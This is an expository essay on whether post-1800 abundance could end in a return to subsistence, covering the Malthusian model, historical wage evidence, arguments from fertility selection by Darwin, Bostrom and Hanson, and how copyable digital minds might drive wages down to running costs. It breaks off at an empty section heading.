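# Whether an age of abundance can end and scarcity return under advanced technology

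## Subsistence, the Malthusian model and the rise of incomes since 1800

In the debate over whether abundance can last, the term means an average income well above what people need to survive and replace themselves. Abundance in this sense is recent. Income per head has risen about ten-fold over the past two centuries, after millennia of stagnant living standards, according to *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011).

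Economists, physicists and philosophers disagree about whether this change is permanent. Some expect population to catch up with resources again, either because people inclined to have many children will make up more of each generation, or because digital minds (minds run on computers) will be cheap to copy. Others think abundance can last without intervention, while others think it can last only if some authority regulates reproduction. A few doubt that a return to subsistence would be so bad. Nearly all use or dispute a model that goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus, the English political economist whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* appeared in 1798.

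### What subsistence means

Subsistence income is the income at which a population only just replaces itself. If people raise more children when they are better off and die younger when they are worse off, then birth and death rates are equal at some income, which is the subsistence level. People living at that level are not necessarily hungry, because it is defined by births and deaths rather than by living conditions.

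The equations behind most empirical work on the subject make this exact. In the notation of *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, the birth rate is c₁ + γw and the death rate is c₂ − δw, where w is the logarithm of the real wage. The coefficient γ is Malthus's "preventive check", the response of births to income: people short of money marry later or have fewer children. The coefficient δ is his "positive check", the response of deaths. Births equal deaths when

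w = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ)

A custom of late marriage lowers c₁ and so raises the wage at which the population stays constant. Disease and violence raise c₂, which also raises that wage for the survivors. Two societies can therefore both be at subsistence while one is considerably richer than the other.

Ashraf and Galor use a simpler version in which each child has a single parent, who spends a fixed share of income on children. If that share is a quarter and a child costs 5 units to raise, a parent with an income of 20 raises exactly one child and has 15 units left to live on, and the population stays constant. At an income of 24, the population grows by a fifth each generation. The subsistence level, here 20, depends on the cost of raising a child and the share of income spent on children, but not on technology. For a digital mind, the corresponding level would be the cost of the hardware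 and energy that keep it running.

### The model in one formula

The Malthusian model joins this account of births and deaths to an account of production:

y = A(R/N)^b

Here y is income per head, A is the level of technology, N is the population, and R is the fixed factor, an input such as land or incoming sunlight that investment cannot increase. The exponent b, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of the fixed factor in production. A 1 per cent larger population lowers income per head by roughly b per cent. Crowding does not lower income per head when b is 0, while at b = 1 total output is A times R and an extra worker adds nothing to it.

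Population grows when income, y, is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Better technology raises income at first, but the population then grows and brings income back down. The society ends up with more people at the old standard of living.

Since R does not change, the growth rate of y equals the growth rate of A minus b times that of N. Income per head therefore rises only while the growth rate of technology exceeds b times that of population. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives the condition as economic growth exceeding population growth. The two conditions are equivalent because total output grows at the rate of A plus (1 − b) times the rate of N.

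If A doubles once and then stays constant while the population grows by 0.5% a year, income per head eventually falls back to its original level. With b = 1, this happens when the population has doubled, after about 139 years. With b = 0.5, the population must quadruple, which takes about 278 years. A real population would grow more slowly as income neared subsistence, so the last part of the fall would take longer. If technology instead improves by 0.5% every year, with the same population growth, income per head stays constant at b = 1 and rises by 0.25% a year at b = 0.5 for as long as the improvement continues.

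The formula leaves out any effect of N on A. Larger populations may speed up technical change, which *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits the economist Ester Boserup with establishing. If technology grows in proportion to N^c, income per head varies as N^(c − b), so it rises with population when c exceeds b. A Malthusian long run requires c to be less than b.

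### How well the model fitted the past

If the model held before the Industrial Revolution, the technically advanced regions of the year 1500 should have been more crowded than others but not richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Because dense population may cause better technology as well as result from it, they used the number of years since each region took up farming as a stand-in for technology. They argue that an early start freed some people from growing food and so led sooner to writing, cities and states. As a check, they predicted the date of farming from the number of domesticable wild species in each region in prehistory, which is very unlikely to have affected population density in 1500 except through the date of farming.

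Figures for both population density and income in 1500 were available for 31 countries. Among these, 1% more time since the start of farming was associated with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per head. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% more people per square kilometre and 0.04% more income per head. Neither income effect differs reliably from zero. The effects on density also appear in the full sample of 147 countries and in the 96 for which the wild-species check was possible.

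The finding on population density is solid. The finding on income rests on 26 to 31 countries, depending on the year, and on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which would be useless here if he had filled the gaps by assuming that Malthus was right. Ashraf and Galor answer that Maddison's figures vary a good deal between countries and over time, and that the income effects stay small when they reweight the data in two different ways. But finding no effect in such a small sample is weak evidence that there was none. The estimate of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.136, so a true effect of 0.4 would be compatible with the data. It is safer to conclude that better technology mostly increased population than that it did not raise incomes at all.

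*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) follows one country over time instead of comparing countries, plotting real wages in England against population from 1250 to 1860. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The formula gives this movement out and back along a single curve when A does not change, and the paper estimates that productivity growth before 1600 was zero. From the changes in wages and population between 1340 and 1360, before and after the Black Death, it calculates a b of 0.70. It assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which is a strong assumption for the Middle Ages, though a constant shortfall in pay would not alter the result.

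Bouscasse and colleagues also measured how strongly population responded to income, and here the model looks much weaker. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague raised wages, they took 354 years to fall halfway back to their old level. If the number of days people worked each year varied as much as some historians believe, the figure drops to 116 years, still about four generations.

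Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, bases much of his case against Malthus on how slowly population pressure builds. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on his blog ACOUP, he accepts that exponential population growth and linear resource growth must end in general poverty, given unlimited time. But farming societies have not had unlimited time. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the American plains and the Eurasian steppe were still grazing land 150 years ago. Farming populations also grew slowly, and an invasion, a plague, a new technique or some other event usually intervened before they had filled the available space. Better methods, wider trade, more mills and draught animals, or a regime that took less from the peasantry could each create what he calls "headroom", which a society might enjoy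 for centuries. States and economic systems rise and fall over such periods, so these are the periods that matter to a historian.

Devereaux adds that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, when it should have stalled if it had reached a ceiling. This is his weaker point, because a population at its ceiling would also keep growing if the ceiling slowly rose.

He also objects to the way the model counts income. Some comforts have little effect on births or survival. When farmers can feed potters and builders as well as themselves, a person may eat the same 3,000 calories as before, but under a tiled roof, off decent pottery and with clean water from an aqueduct. This is compatible with the definition of subsistence, but it means that wages measured in grain, a common yardstick for the period, can stay flat while life improves.

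Devereaux does not reject the model. In the same ACOUP post he counts the downward pressure on European wages before the Black Death, and their rise after it, among the "Malthusian interactions" of history, though he doubts that a population 10 or 15% smaller would have made the plague much less deadly. His account is close to the English estimates. Population growth does lower incomes, but in human populations the effect takes a century or more to act. This is inconsistent with the "iron law of wages", under which pay is at subsistence nearly all the time. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of just 3% per decade would have doubled the wage towards which pre-industrial England was tending, so the model allows for golden ages such as those of Song China or seventeenth-century Holland. In their model, wages fall back over several centuries once productivity growth falters.

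A long period of plenty is also poor evidence that no ceiling exists. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models a farming people who settle new land and do not limit their births. They first have a surplus, sometimes a long one, during which birth and death rates stay constant, so people could not use those rates to foresee the shortages that follow. Food shortages then quickly raise deaths and cut births, and hardship continues indefinitely. More land or higher yields lengthen the surplus, but how strongly hunger affects births and deaths does not change its length. This is a result from a model, and new techniques could keep postponing the shortages.

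### How incomes escaped

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England began to grow around 1600, at about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. At first, population growth absorbed much of the gain. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, or 10.4% per decade. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages fell slightly even as productivity rose, part of a period that historians call Engels' Pause. Friedrich Engels argued that capitalists had kept the gains from industry, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause to growth in the number of workers.

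The weight of land then fell. People, draught animals and firewood had supplied most of the country's energy, and all three need land to grow food, fodder or trees, whereas coal-fired steam engines did not. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal accounted for almost all of the increase. In the version of their model that treats capital separately, Bouscasse and colleagues find that the weight of land dropped from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. By a rough calculation with the growth rule, population growth of 10.4% per decade reduces income per head by about 5.6% each decade at a weight of 0.54, more than productivity growth of 5% can offset. At a weight of 0.29 the reduction is about 3%, so incomes rise.

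They also estimate that, with land's weight in production as low as it had become by 1860, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages 19-fold, even if births and deaths had kept responding to income as before. By this estimate, the escape did not strictly require a fall in the birth rate. But it would have taken centuries of unbroken productivity growth, with no other fixed factor taking over land's role, and physical limits may not allow that.

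The birth rate did fall. The demographic transition is the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that has accompanied rising wealth. Population grows fast while births remain high, then slows once they drop, often to below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant (about 2.1 where child mortality is low). Malthus wrote near the start of Britain's transition, and Devereaux argues that he mistook its exceptional population growth for the normal pattern. By the late nineteenth century, higher incomes went with fewer children, the reverse of what the model assumed. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this was because education had become more valuable, which encouraged parents to spend more on each child, and because women had gained bargaining power within marriage. According to ACOUP, virtually every society that has grown wealthier and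 better educated has gone through the transition, and those that started later have often gone through it faster.

The demographic transition stopped gains in technology from turning into larger populations. With population N constant, any growth in technology A raises income per head, whatever the value of b. Neither side disputes that the transition happened, but its permanence is in dispute. Bostrom attributes the past two centuries of rising incomes to slow human reproduction and to preferences that evolution has not yet fitted to modern conditions, and he thinks that either could change.

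### Four claims about a return to scarcity

Predictions of renewed scarcity often fail to distinguish four claims: that average income falls, that median income falls, that wages fall, and that existing people become poor. The Malthusian model concerns average income. The other three claims need further assumptions, mostly about who owns what.

If 900 people who live on 10 each join a group of 100 people with an income of 100 each, average income drops from 100 to 19 and median income from 100 to 10, even though nobody in the original group has lost anything. Average and median can also move in opposite directions. If nobody joins, but income falls to 80 for 90 of the original 100 people and rises to 400 for the other 10, the average goes up to 112 and the median goes down to 80.

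Wages differ from average income because part of output goes to the owners of land, the fixed factor. If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, the formula gives a wage of (1 − b)y, and landowners receive the remaining share b of output. If the population then grows while technology and land stay the same, wages fall in proportion to income per head, but the rent on each unit of land, bA(N/R)^(1 − b), rises. Wages can also lag behind incomes because people work longer. Daily real wages in England rose only modestly between 1740 and 1860, while income per head rose quite substantially if, as one set of estimates suggests, people were working many more days a year.

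Whether existing people become poor therefore depends on what they live on and how fast the change happens. People who live only on their wages bear the whole fall in wages, while those who own land, or shares in whatever other input becomes scarce, may gain from the same change if they can keep what they own. A return to subsistence at the pace of pre-industrial England would mainly affect people not yet born. Bostrom's uploads, human minds copied into computers, could double in number within days, and a return to subsistence at that speed would affect people already alive.

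## The view that abundance is a passing phase

The idea that the past two centuries are an exception is older than any discussion of uploads. Charles Galton Darwin, an English physicist and grandson of the naturalist, defended it in his book *The Next Million Years* (1952). He borrowed his method from the physics of gases, where the pressure of billions of molecules is predictable even though the path of each one is not. According to *Million-Year Prophecy*, Time's review of the book, he expected large numbers of people to be just as predictable over long periods.

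Darwin needed facts that stay constant for his forecast, and he relied on the earth's climate, its finite size and inherited human nature. The Spectator's review, *A Depressing World* (1952), explains that he chose a million years because nature takes roughly that long to produce a new species. He compared the exercise to climatology, which can identify a place as desert without forecasting the rain on any given day.

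### The island and the potatoes

By 1956 Darwin was explaining the argument with an imaginary island, cut off from the rest of the world. Its peasants farm all the land, and most families raise more than two children. They store food in good years, but two or three bad harvests in a row leave them short, and two or three times a century a run of four brings famine. These famines determine the average size of the population.

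Then a ship carrying potatoes runs aground. The new crop doubles the yield of every acre, famine disappears, and a golden age begins. The islanders forget about the potatoes and credit their easy life to their own cleverness. After a century or two the population has doubled, the harvest is again only just enough, and the famines return. Darwin thought something very similar had happened in Ireland in the 1840s. In the Malthusian formula, the potatoes double A once.

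Darwin believed the whole world was living in such a golden age. By the estimates he used, world population rose only from about 350 million at the start of the Christian era to 470 million in 1650, but then reached 2.5 billion by the 1950s. Science and New World farmland had played the same role as the potatoes. He took one doubling a century as the natural rate for a reasonably well-fed people. At that rate, population would grow 1,024-fold in a thousand years and about a million-fold in two thousand, when people would have room to stand on the earth's land but not to lie down. War would hardly slow this growth, since he calculated that a war killing five million people would set it back by less than three months.

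The arithmetic proves that such growth must stop, but not that hunger will stop it, since people might have fewer children. Darwin knew this, and later writers developed the part of his argument that answers it.

### Birth control and the missing instinct

Darwin (1953), in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, replied to a critic who had told the Planned Parenthood Federation that voluntary family planning would solve the problem. He thought chemists would probably soon discover a cheap contraceptive pill that anyone could use, but he still regarded birth control as "a palliative, not as a cure", like a drug that eases an elderly patient's last years.

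His reason was that many people lack what Darwin called a "procreative" instinct, the desire for children before one has any. Animals don't need it, because the sexual instinct produces young and the parental instinct keeps them alive. But contraception lets people satisfy the sexual instinct without having children. Some people do have the procreative instinct, in varying degrees, and those who have it most will presumably have the most children. Each generation will therefore contain a larger share of people who want children for their own sake. He expected this to happen painlessly and almost unnoticed, much as mate choice gave many birds their plumage.

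Darwin wrote that if the new instinct to want children ever became as strong as the sexual instinct, it would destroy all prospect of general prosperity. He thought this unlikely, because a much smaller change would be enough to maintain the human race. But selection would continue after the species was safe, because people who want six children leave more descendants than people who want three. This remains true until the larger families can no longer keep their children alive.

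Religious creeds could have the same effect sooner than instincts. Most children adopt their parents' creed, so a religion that forbids the pill will gain members once everyone else uses it. One objection is that small families give their children a better start. Darwin answered that the children of large families also survive in prosperous times, and that larger numbers will be an advantage in the disorder of bad times. He added that parents limit their families when they are dissatisfied with the life their children can expect, and that people used to hardship will tolerate conditions others would find unbearable.

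Darwin concluded that no partial solution could be stable. If half the world kept its numbers constant, it would prosper for a generation or two, but the other half would keep growing and eventually vastly outnumber it. If the growing half doubled every century, it would make up two-thirds of the world's population after a hundred years and 97% after five hundred. A worldwide creed against large families would avoid this, but Darwin saw little hope of one, since existing religions depend largely on their differences from one another. A strong world government could also impose a limit. Time reported that he expected such a government to last a few centuries at most, after which rebellious groups would start to outbreed the rest.

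However, the growing half can swamp the other half only if it can enter its territory. Otherwise, the growing half becomes poor while its neighbours stay rich. The Spectator's reviewer understood Darwin to mean that pressure from outside would automatically refill any region where the birth rate had fallen. That assumes borders and property would fail to hold, and his remark about disorder is weak support for this assumption.

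Some of Darwin's beliefs about population were those of the eugenics movement, and he published his reply to Osborn in its British journal. He held that the most socially useful families have the fewest children, and Time's summary describes "backward but ambitious races" outbreeding prosperous neighbours. But the argument from selection requires only that family size varies and that children take after their parents, whoever has the larger families.

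### Why two centuries of rising income do not settle the matter

Darwin's gap in the instincts is one case of what Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human dispositions evolved in a different environment and do not maximise the number of descendants in the modern one. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any children they could not support.

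Critics of Malthus point to two hundred years in which living conditions improved without population control. Bostrom replies that preferences about family size and slow human biology held population growth back throughout that period. A couple can produce about one child a year, and a child takes about 15 years to mature. Two centuries is only about seven generations, too few to show whether selection will change those preferences.

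A record that fits both views cannot support the prediction of scarcity either, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He wrote the paper to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing good outcomes, and he presents its bleak scenarios as possibilities.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, lists dispositions that might spread under modern conditions: an aversion to contraceptives, a strong desire for big families, and perhaps a distaste for long education. Culture could produce the same results faster than genes. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average. The sect kept growing even though many members left. He writes that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" if the human habitat were "magically frozen in its present state".

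That condition is demanding, and Bostrom argues in the same essay that a static future is implausible. If each generation meets new contraceptives, careers and amusements, a trait that led to large families among the parents may not do so among the children, and selection must start again on another trait. Darwin's procreative instinct would be more robust than most such traits, because new inventions can't bypass a direct wish for children as easily as they can an aversion to one kind of pill.

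### Hanson's dream time

*Future Fertility* (Hanson 2009), a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, begins with young women who are sure they do not want children and find a decade later that they do. Hanson argues that humanity is no better at discovering its future wishes by introspection. He regards the demographic transition as a mistake in evolutionary terms. If our ancestors had repeatedly lived through long booms, they would have evolved to have more children during them. Instead, we seem to respond instinctively to modern wealth as if it were some ancient situation in which having fewer children was an advantage, though he admits that nobody understands this well.

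When Hanson wrote, groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, were slowly growing as a share of the population. He does not predict that any particular group will keep growing, since each may break up or merge into the society around it. He claims that in the long run a substantial part of humanity will have a heritable inclination to double its numbers at least every century. Once the economy doubles less often than that, income per head must fall, and it can keep falling until people cannot afford more children.

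A population can double every century with only about 2.6 children per woman, given thirty years between generations and low child mortality. A group that starts as one person in a thousand and grows at that rate, while everyone else's numbers stay constant, will be half the population after roughly a thousand years.

Hanson says his argument requires that society remain competitive, without strong central coordination, and that enough people be free to choose how many children they have at something near the real cost. A permanent, heavy tax on large families could therefore defeat the argument, even without a ban. He also asks why the next million years should be different, given that selection kept humanity near subsistence until about 1800. The English wage evidence only partly supports him, because incomes took centuries to fall back after the plagues.

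Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) names the present era after the Aboriginal Australian term for the time that established a society's values and laws. He expects our distant descendants to resemble our foraging ancestors in important ways, living near subsistence in many separate, slowly changing cultures and behaving in ways that suit their circumstances. Our own period differs because wealth lets people act on false beliefs, or on values that leave them few descendants, and still live long and happy lives. Low fertility is one result, and he expects it to disappear when the wealth does.

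Fifteen years later, Hanson decided that he had stopped thinking too soon. He had noticed that cultural variety and selection among cultures had declined, but not that cultures had begun to change faster from within. He also had not considered how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. In *Staying Like Foragers* he says that present civilisation will probably fall and be replaced by others, such as ones built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). He was still discussing the "dream time" in an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025).

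In the 2009 posts, scarcity returns as fertile minorities gradually fill a rich world. In the later view, it returns by a different route. If the majority culture collapses first, population may fall for a while. In the Malthusian formula, that leaves more land per person and raises incomes, unless technology also declines. Incomes would then fall to subsistence only after the successor societies had grown to fill the space.

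### The argument in four premises

Darwin, Bostrom and Hanson differ in emphasis, but their arguments from selection share a structure:

1. **Heritable variation in reproduction.** Under modern conditions people differ in how many children they raise, and children of large families tend to have large families themselves, through genes or upbringing.
2. **Bounded growth.** Total output eventually grows more slowly than the most fertile groups do.
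3. **No lasting coordination.** No government, creed or agreement keeps births down everywhere and permanently.
4. **Enough time.** Civilisation survives, and the other conditions hold, until the fertile groups make up most of the population and have outgrown their resources.

The four claims together imply that average income falls until even the most fertile groups can only replace themselves, but this no longer follows if any one of them is false.

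If children of large families grow up to have no more children than anyone else, large families add people to the next generation without raising its average fertility. If the tendency to have large families is only partly passed on, a high-fertility group may or may not keep growing. A sect whose women have five children each still grows by about a fifth per generation if it loses half of those children to the surrounding society, but it shrinks if it loses three in five.

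If growth has no bound, output that doubles every fifty years will outgrow a population that doubles every hundred, and income per head will double each century. But selection would continue to favour groups that grow faster. At nine children per woman and thirty years to a generation, a population grows by nearly 5% a year, while Bostrom put the growth of the world economy at about 3% a year over the three decades before he wrote. Output would have to grow faster than a population whose parents raise as many children as they can, even if that is more than today's fertile minorities have. Bostrom adds that even settling space in all directions at the speed of light would increase resources only as a power of time, whereas unrestrained population growth is exponential.

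A permanent worldwide limit on births would keep incomes high even if everyone came to want ten children. Darwin accepted that policy can influence population size for a time, citing French family allowances, which had recently reversed a decline, but he argued that no such policy lasts. A reader commenting on *This is the Dream Time* thought it unreasonable to assume that people will be free to reproduce, because societies will restrict reproduction where it causes problems, especially for whoever is in charge.

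Long timescales also support the argument less than Darwin supposed. Over a million years, every weak government has time to fall, but a durable one also has many chances to arise, and one that could prevent its own overthrow would need to arise only once. Hanson allows for this possibility when he writes that a few choices about coordination, made during the dream time, might permanently change the options open to our descendants.

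This view depends on there being enough time, and each writer had a different period in mind. Darwin expected ordinary population growth to end the golden age within about a century, but the hunger he forecast for the year 2000 did not arrive on the scale he expected. He applied his separate argument about instincts "only thousands of years ahead". He made no prediction beyond a million years, except that, as Time reported, a new human species might by then keep its numbers down without starvation. Bostrom allows many generations for genetic change and less time for cultural change, but he thinks the transition could be almost instantaneous for uploads that copy themselves freely. Hanson's range is "a thousand to a million years".

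Even a thousand years is more than thirty generations, and in that time technology may change how people reproduce and what they want. Darwin assumed that human nature would stay much the same for at least a hundred thousand years, apart from the slow growth of the procreative instinct. Hanson doesn't assume this, and he expects that descendants with very different bodies, whose designs are stored in computer files instead of DNA, would still be subject to selection.

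## The view that copied minds would bring wages down to running costs

Selection among human families would take centuries to bring a rich society back to subsistence. Digital minds might do it in a few years, because copying avoids the slow maturation and weak desire for children that limit human population growth. A copied mind is already an adult with the memories and skills of its original, so it can immediately start work or be copied again.

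Profit can drive population growth through copying even if nobody wants offspring or more people around. Raising a child costs parents a great deal and rarely earns the money back, but a copy that can do a well-paid job will repay whoever financed it. Hanson worked out the consequences long before his posts on the dream time.

### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains before learning to design intelligence. They would model small units such as synapses and cells, record the state and connections of every unit in one person's brain, and run the model on a computer. He compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The result, which he called an upload and later an emulation or "em", would behave like the original person and could do that person's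 job.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with nothing while she keeps her possessions, spouse and job. She agrees if she expects the copy's wages to support a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She has a reason to keep agreeing to new copies until lawyers' wages fall to her minimum.

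Even if most uploaded lawyers refused such offers, their pay would still fall, because the few who accepted could be copied to supply as many lawyers as clients would hire. Wages in contract law would fall to nearly the lowest that any capable upload would accept. Many lawyers would lose their work even as the number of lawyers rose, and copies of one person might fill much of the profession. If only one person in a million were both suitable and willing, a world of 8 billion people would still have 8,000 candidates. Hanson adds in a footnote that the argument requires enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

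Wages would also fall in occupations that no upload has trained for. If a job pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, a lender can profit by financing a copy that learns it. Several things would slow this down. Early uploads without good bodies would compete poorly for physical work, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers learn most of a job from colleagues, which takes time. A thousand copies of one mind would also be less useful in a trade that needs varied ideas.

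According to Hanson, wages could stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making, or they could keep falling until a copy cannot pay for its own upkeep. He expected uploads' reluctance to make copies to fade over many rounds of copying, because those most willing to accept hard lives would leave the most copies.

### Machines as complements and as substitutes

The 1994 essay argued in words. In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a growth model that also had to explain why machines have mostly raised wages so far. A machine complements workers when it does a different job and makes theirs more valuable, and it substitutes for them when it does the same job. Carriages complemented horses, for example, but cars replaced them. The simplest version of the model is

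Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is output, A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents are the weights of the inputs. L is the sum of human workers, H, and machines able to do human work, U.

At first such a machine costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one and U is zero. Ordinary computers complement people, and wages rise in step with output per person. Computers keep getting cheaper until using hardware to run a mind earns as much as using it for other computing. From then on, investors build machine workers whenever the wage exceeds the yearly cost of the hardware, and the extra workers bring the wage back down to that cost.

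The yearly cost includes the hardware's loss of value. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so a $10,000 machine is worth about $7,070 after one year. To break even, it must earn more than $2,900 that year, plus interest. At constant interest rates, wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

In his numerical example, labour has a weight of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and ordinary computers 0.02, while the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Output grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. The same equations imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker falls even though total output is growing quickly.

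Even as wages fall, the machines can still pay for themselves, because the wage always covers the cost of their hardware. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the wage would stay level at the cost of running a mind, and further growth would increase the number of minds. This is the Malthusian model with machines in place of peasants. A human competing for the same job still has to buy food, and the wage may not cover it.

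A more gradual version of the model ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then move up the ranking. For a long time people gain, because cheap machine work elsewhere makes their remaining jobs more valuable. The change could still be quick. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

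Hanson's conclusion has exceptions. Even at the end, human wages can keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs grows without limit, or if customers insist on human service. When he gives such service a permanent weight of 0.05, human wages rise with output and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

The model predicts that wages will rise for a long time before they fall, so rising wages today neither contradict nor confirm it. Its growth figures deserve less trust than its wage result, partly because it assumes that producers can build any amount of hardware instantly. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. The paper also cited a projection, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would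 begin doubling every year or two around 2025, which did not happen. The wage result rests on weaker assumptions, namely that machines can do the whole of a job and that investors are free to build more of them.

### The parts of an em's wage

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", whose economy might double every few weeks because factories could make workers as fast as any other equipment. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. He expects this by the time 1,000 people have been scanned to make ems that compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available.

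io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from the period when Hanson was writing the book, explains why wages would stay somewhat above that cost. The wage for a type of job has three parts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware;
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

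Training that costs $1 million adds $100 to the cost of each copy if 10,000 copies share the expense, but $100,000 if only ten do. Rare specialities would therefore pay more than common ones, although the extra might go to whoever financed the training. General talent would earn almost no premium, because copying an outstanding lawyer costs no more than copying a mediocre one. The book suggests, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in a 2016 review on Econlib, that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

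The running cost of an hour's work also depends on how much a mind rests. An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies hardware all day, while a copy that starts work in the morning and ends after eight hours needs only a third as much hardware for the same work. Hanson told io9 that most em workers would be copies of this kind. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run continuously, such copies could do the same work for about $333. Wages could fall that far only if enough minds accepted such short lives.

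In the same Econlib review, Caplan called some of Hanson's claims "insane" and described the Malthusian model as a colossal failure for biological humans. But he thought the model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

### How fast wages could fall

Suppose a job pays the first digital worker $100,000 a year, running a mind costs $1,000 a year, and the wage is proportional to N^−0.5, where N is the number of copies. If the number of copies grows a hundredfold, the wage falls to a tenth. The table compares a population that doubles every month, roughly the pace Hanson imagines for ems, with one that doubles every 25 years, which is fast for humans.

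| Copies | Wage per copy | Total wages | Time at monthly doubling | Time at 25-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1 million | 7 months | 166 years |
| 2,500 | $2,000 | $5 million | 11 months | 282 years |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | 13 months | 332 years |

The wage falls to running cost once the number of workers has grown 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings. By then each worker earns a hundredth of the starting wage, but total pay has risen a hundredfold. This is how Hanson can predict both falling wages and growing total wealth.

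At this exponent, technology must grow half as fast as the number of workers to keep the wage from falling. If the population doubles every 25 years, technology must grow about 1.4% a year, which modern economies have often managed. If the population doubles every month, technology must grow 41% a month, or 64-fold in a year. Even if technology doubled every year, an extraordinary pace, the wage would fall to running cost in 16 months instead of 13.

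The example depends on the exponent b in the Malthusian formula. If factories expand buildings, machines and power supplies as quickly as they add minds, crowding is weaker and b is smaller. At an exponent of 0.1, the number of copies would have to double 66 times before the wage fell to $1,000, which would take five and a half years at the monthly pace. But 66 doublings would produce about 100 billion billion copies. Energy, space or cooling would run short long before that and make crowding severe again, so a weaker effect delays the fall in wages but does not prevent it.

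Monthly doubling is a guess. Hanson bases his estimate of a few weeks per doubling on the time today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and on past jumps in the rate of economic growth. If each doubling took five years instead, the same fall in wages would take 66 years.

### Why an income guarantee would go bankrupt

A government might try to protect digital minds from falling wages by promising each one a minimum income. Bostrom argues that such a programme, combined with unlimited copying, would very quickly go bankrupt even if the economy grew extremely fast. Guaranteeing $1,000 a year to a million uploads costs $1 billion a year. If their number doubles every month, the bill passes $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's present output, within 17 months. If output starts at that level and doubles every year, the bill overtakes it about six weeks later.

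The guarantee also removes the labour market's limit on copying. Investors would otherwise stop financing copies that could not earn enough to cover their running costs, but under the guarantee even a copy that earns nothing costs its maker nothing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say that such population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". But the number of running minds cannot outgrow the supply of hardware, so the government would probably start breaking its promises before the payments grew that large.

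Bostrom returned to the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, meaning futures in which no single agent takes control. He expected human workers in such futures to earn about what their machine substitutes cost, which might be too little to live on. Any population, human or machine, will tend to grow until resources run short if its new members draw on a common pool. New members don't drain the pool if parents, or minds that copy themselves, must provide for their offspring out of their own resources.

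A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, proposed a guarantee on this principle. An original and all its copies would form one "citizen unit" with one basic income, however many members it had. In the example above, the guarantee would cost $1 billion a year as long as there were a million units. Critics in the discussion objected that units with many members would contain most of the population, so the typical mind could still be poor. They also noted that a copy that had grown very different from its original might want to leave and start its own unit, with its own basic income. In response, the proposer suggested a yearly quota for new units, tied to economic growth. The guarantee would then be solvent only because the government had limited the number of claimants.

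### What could keep wages up

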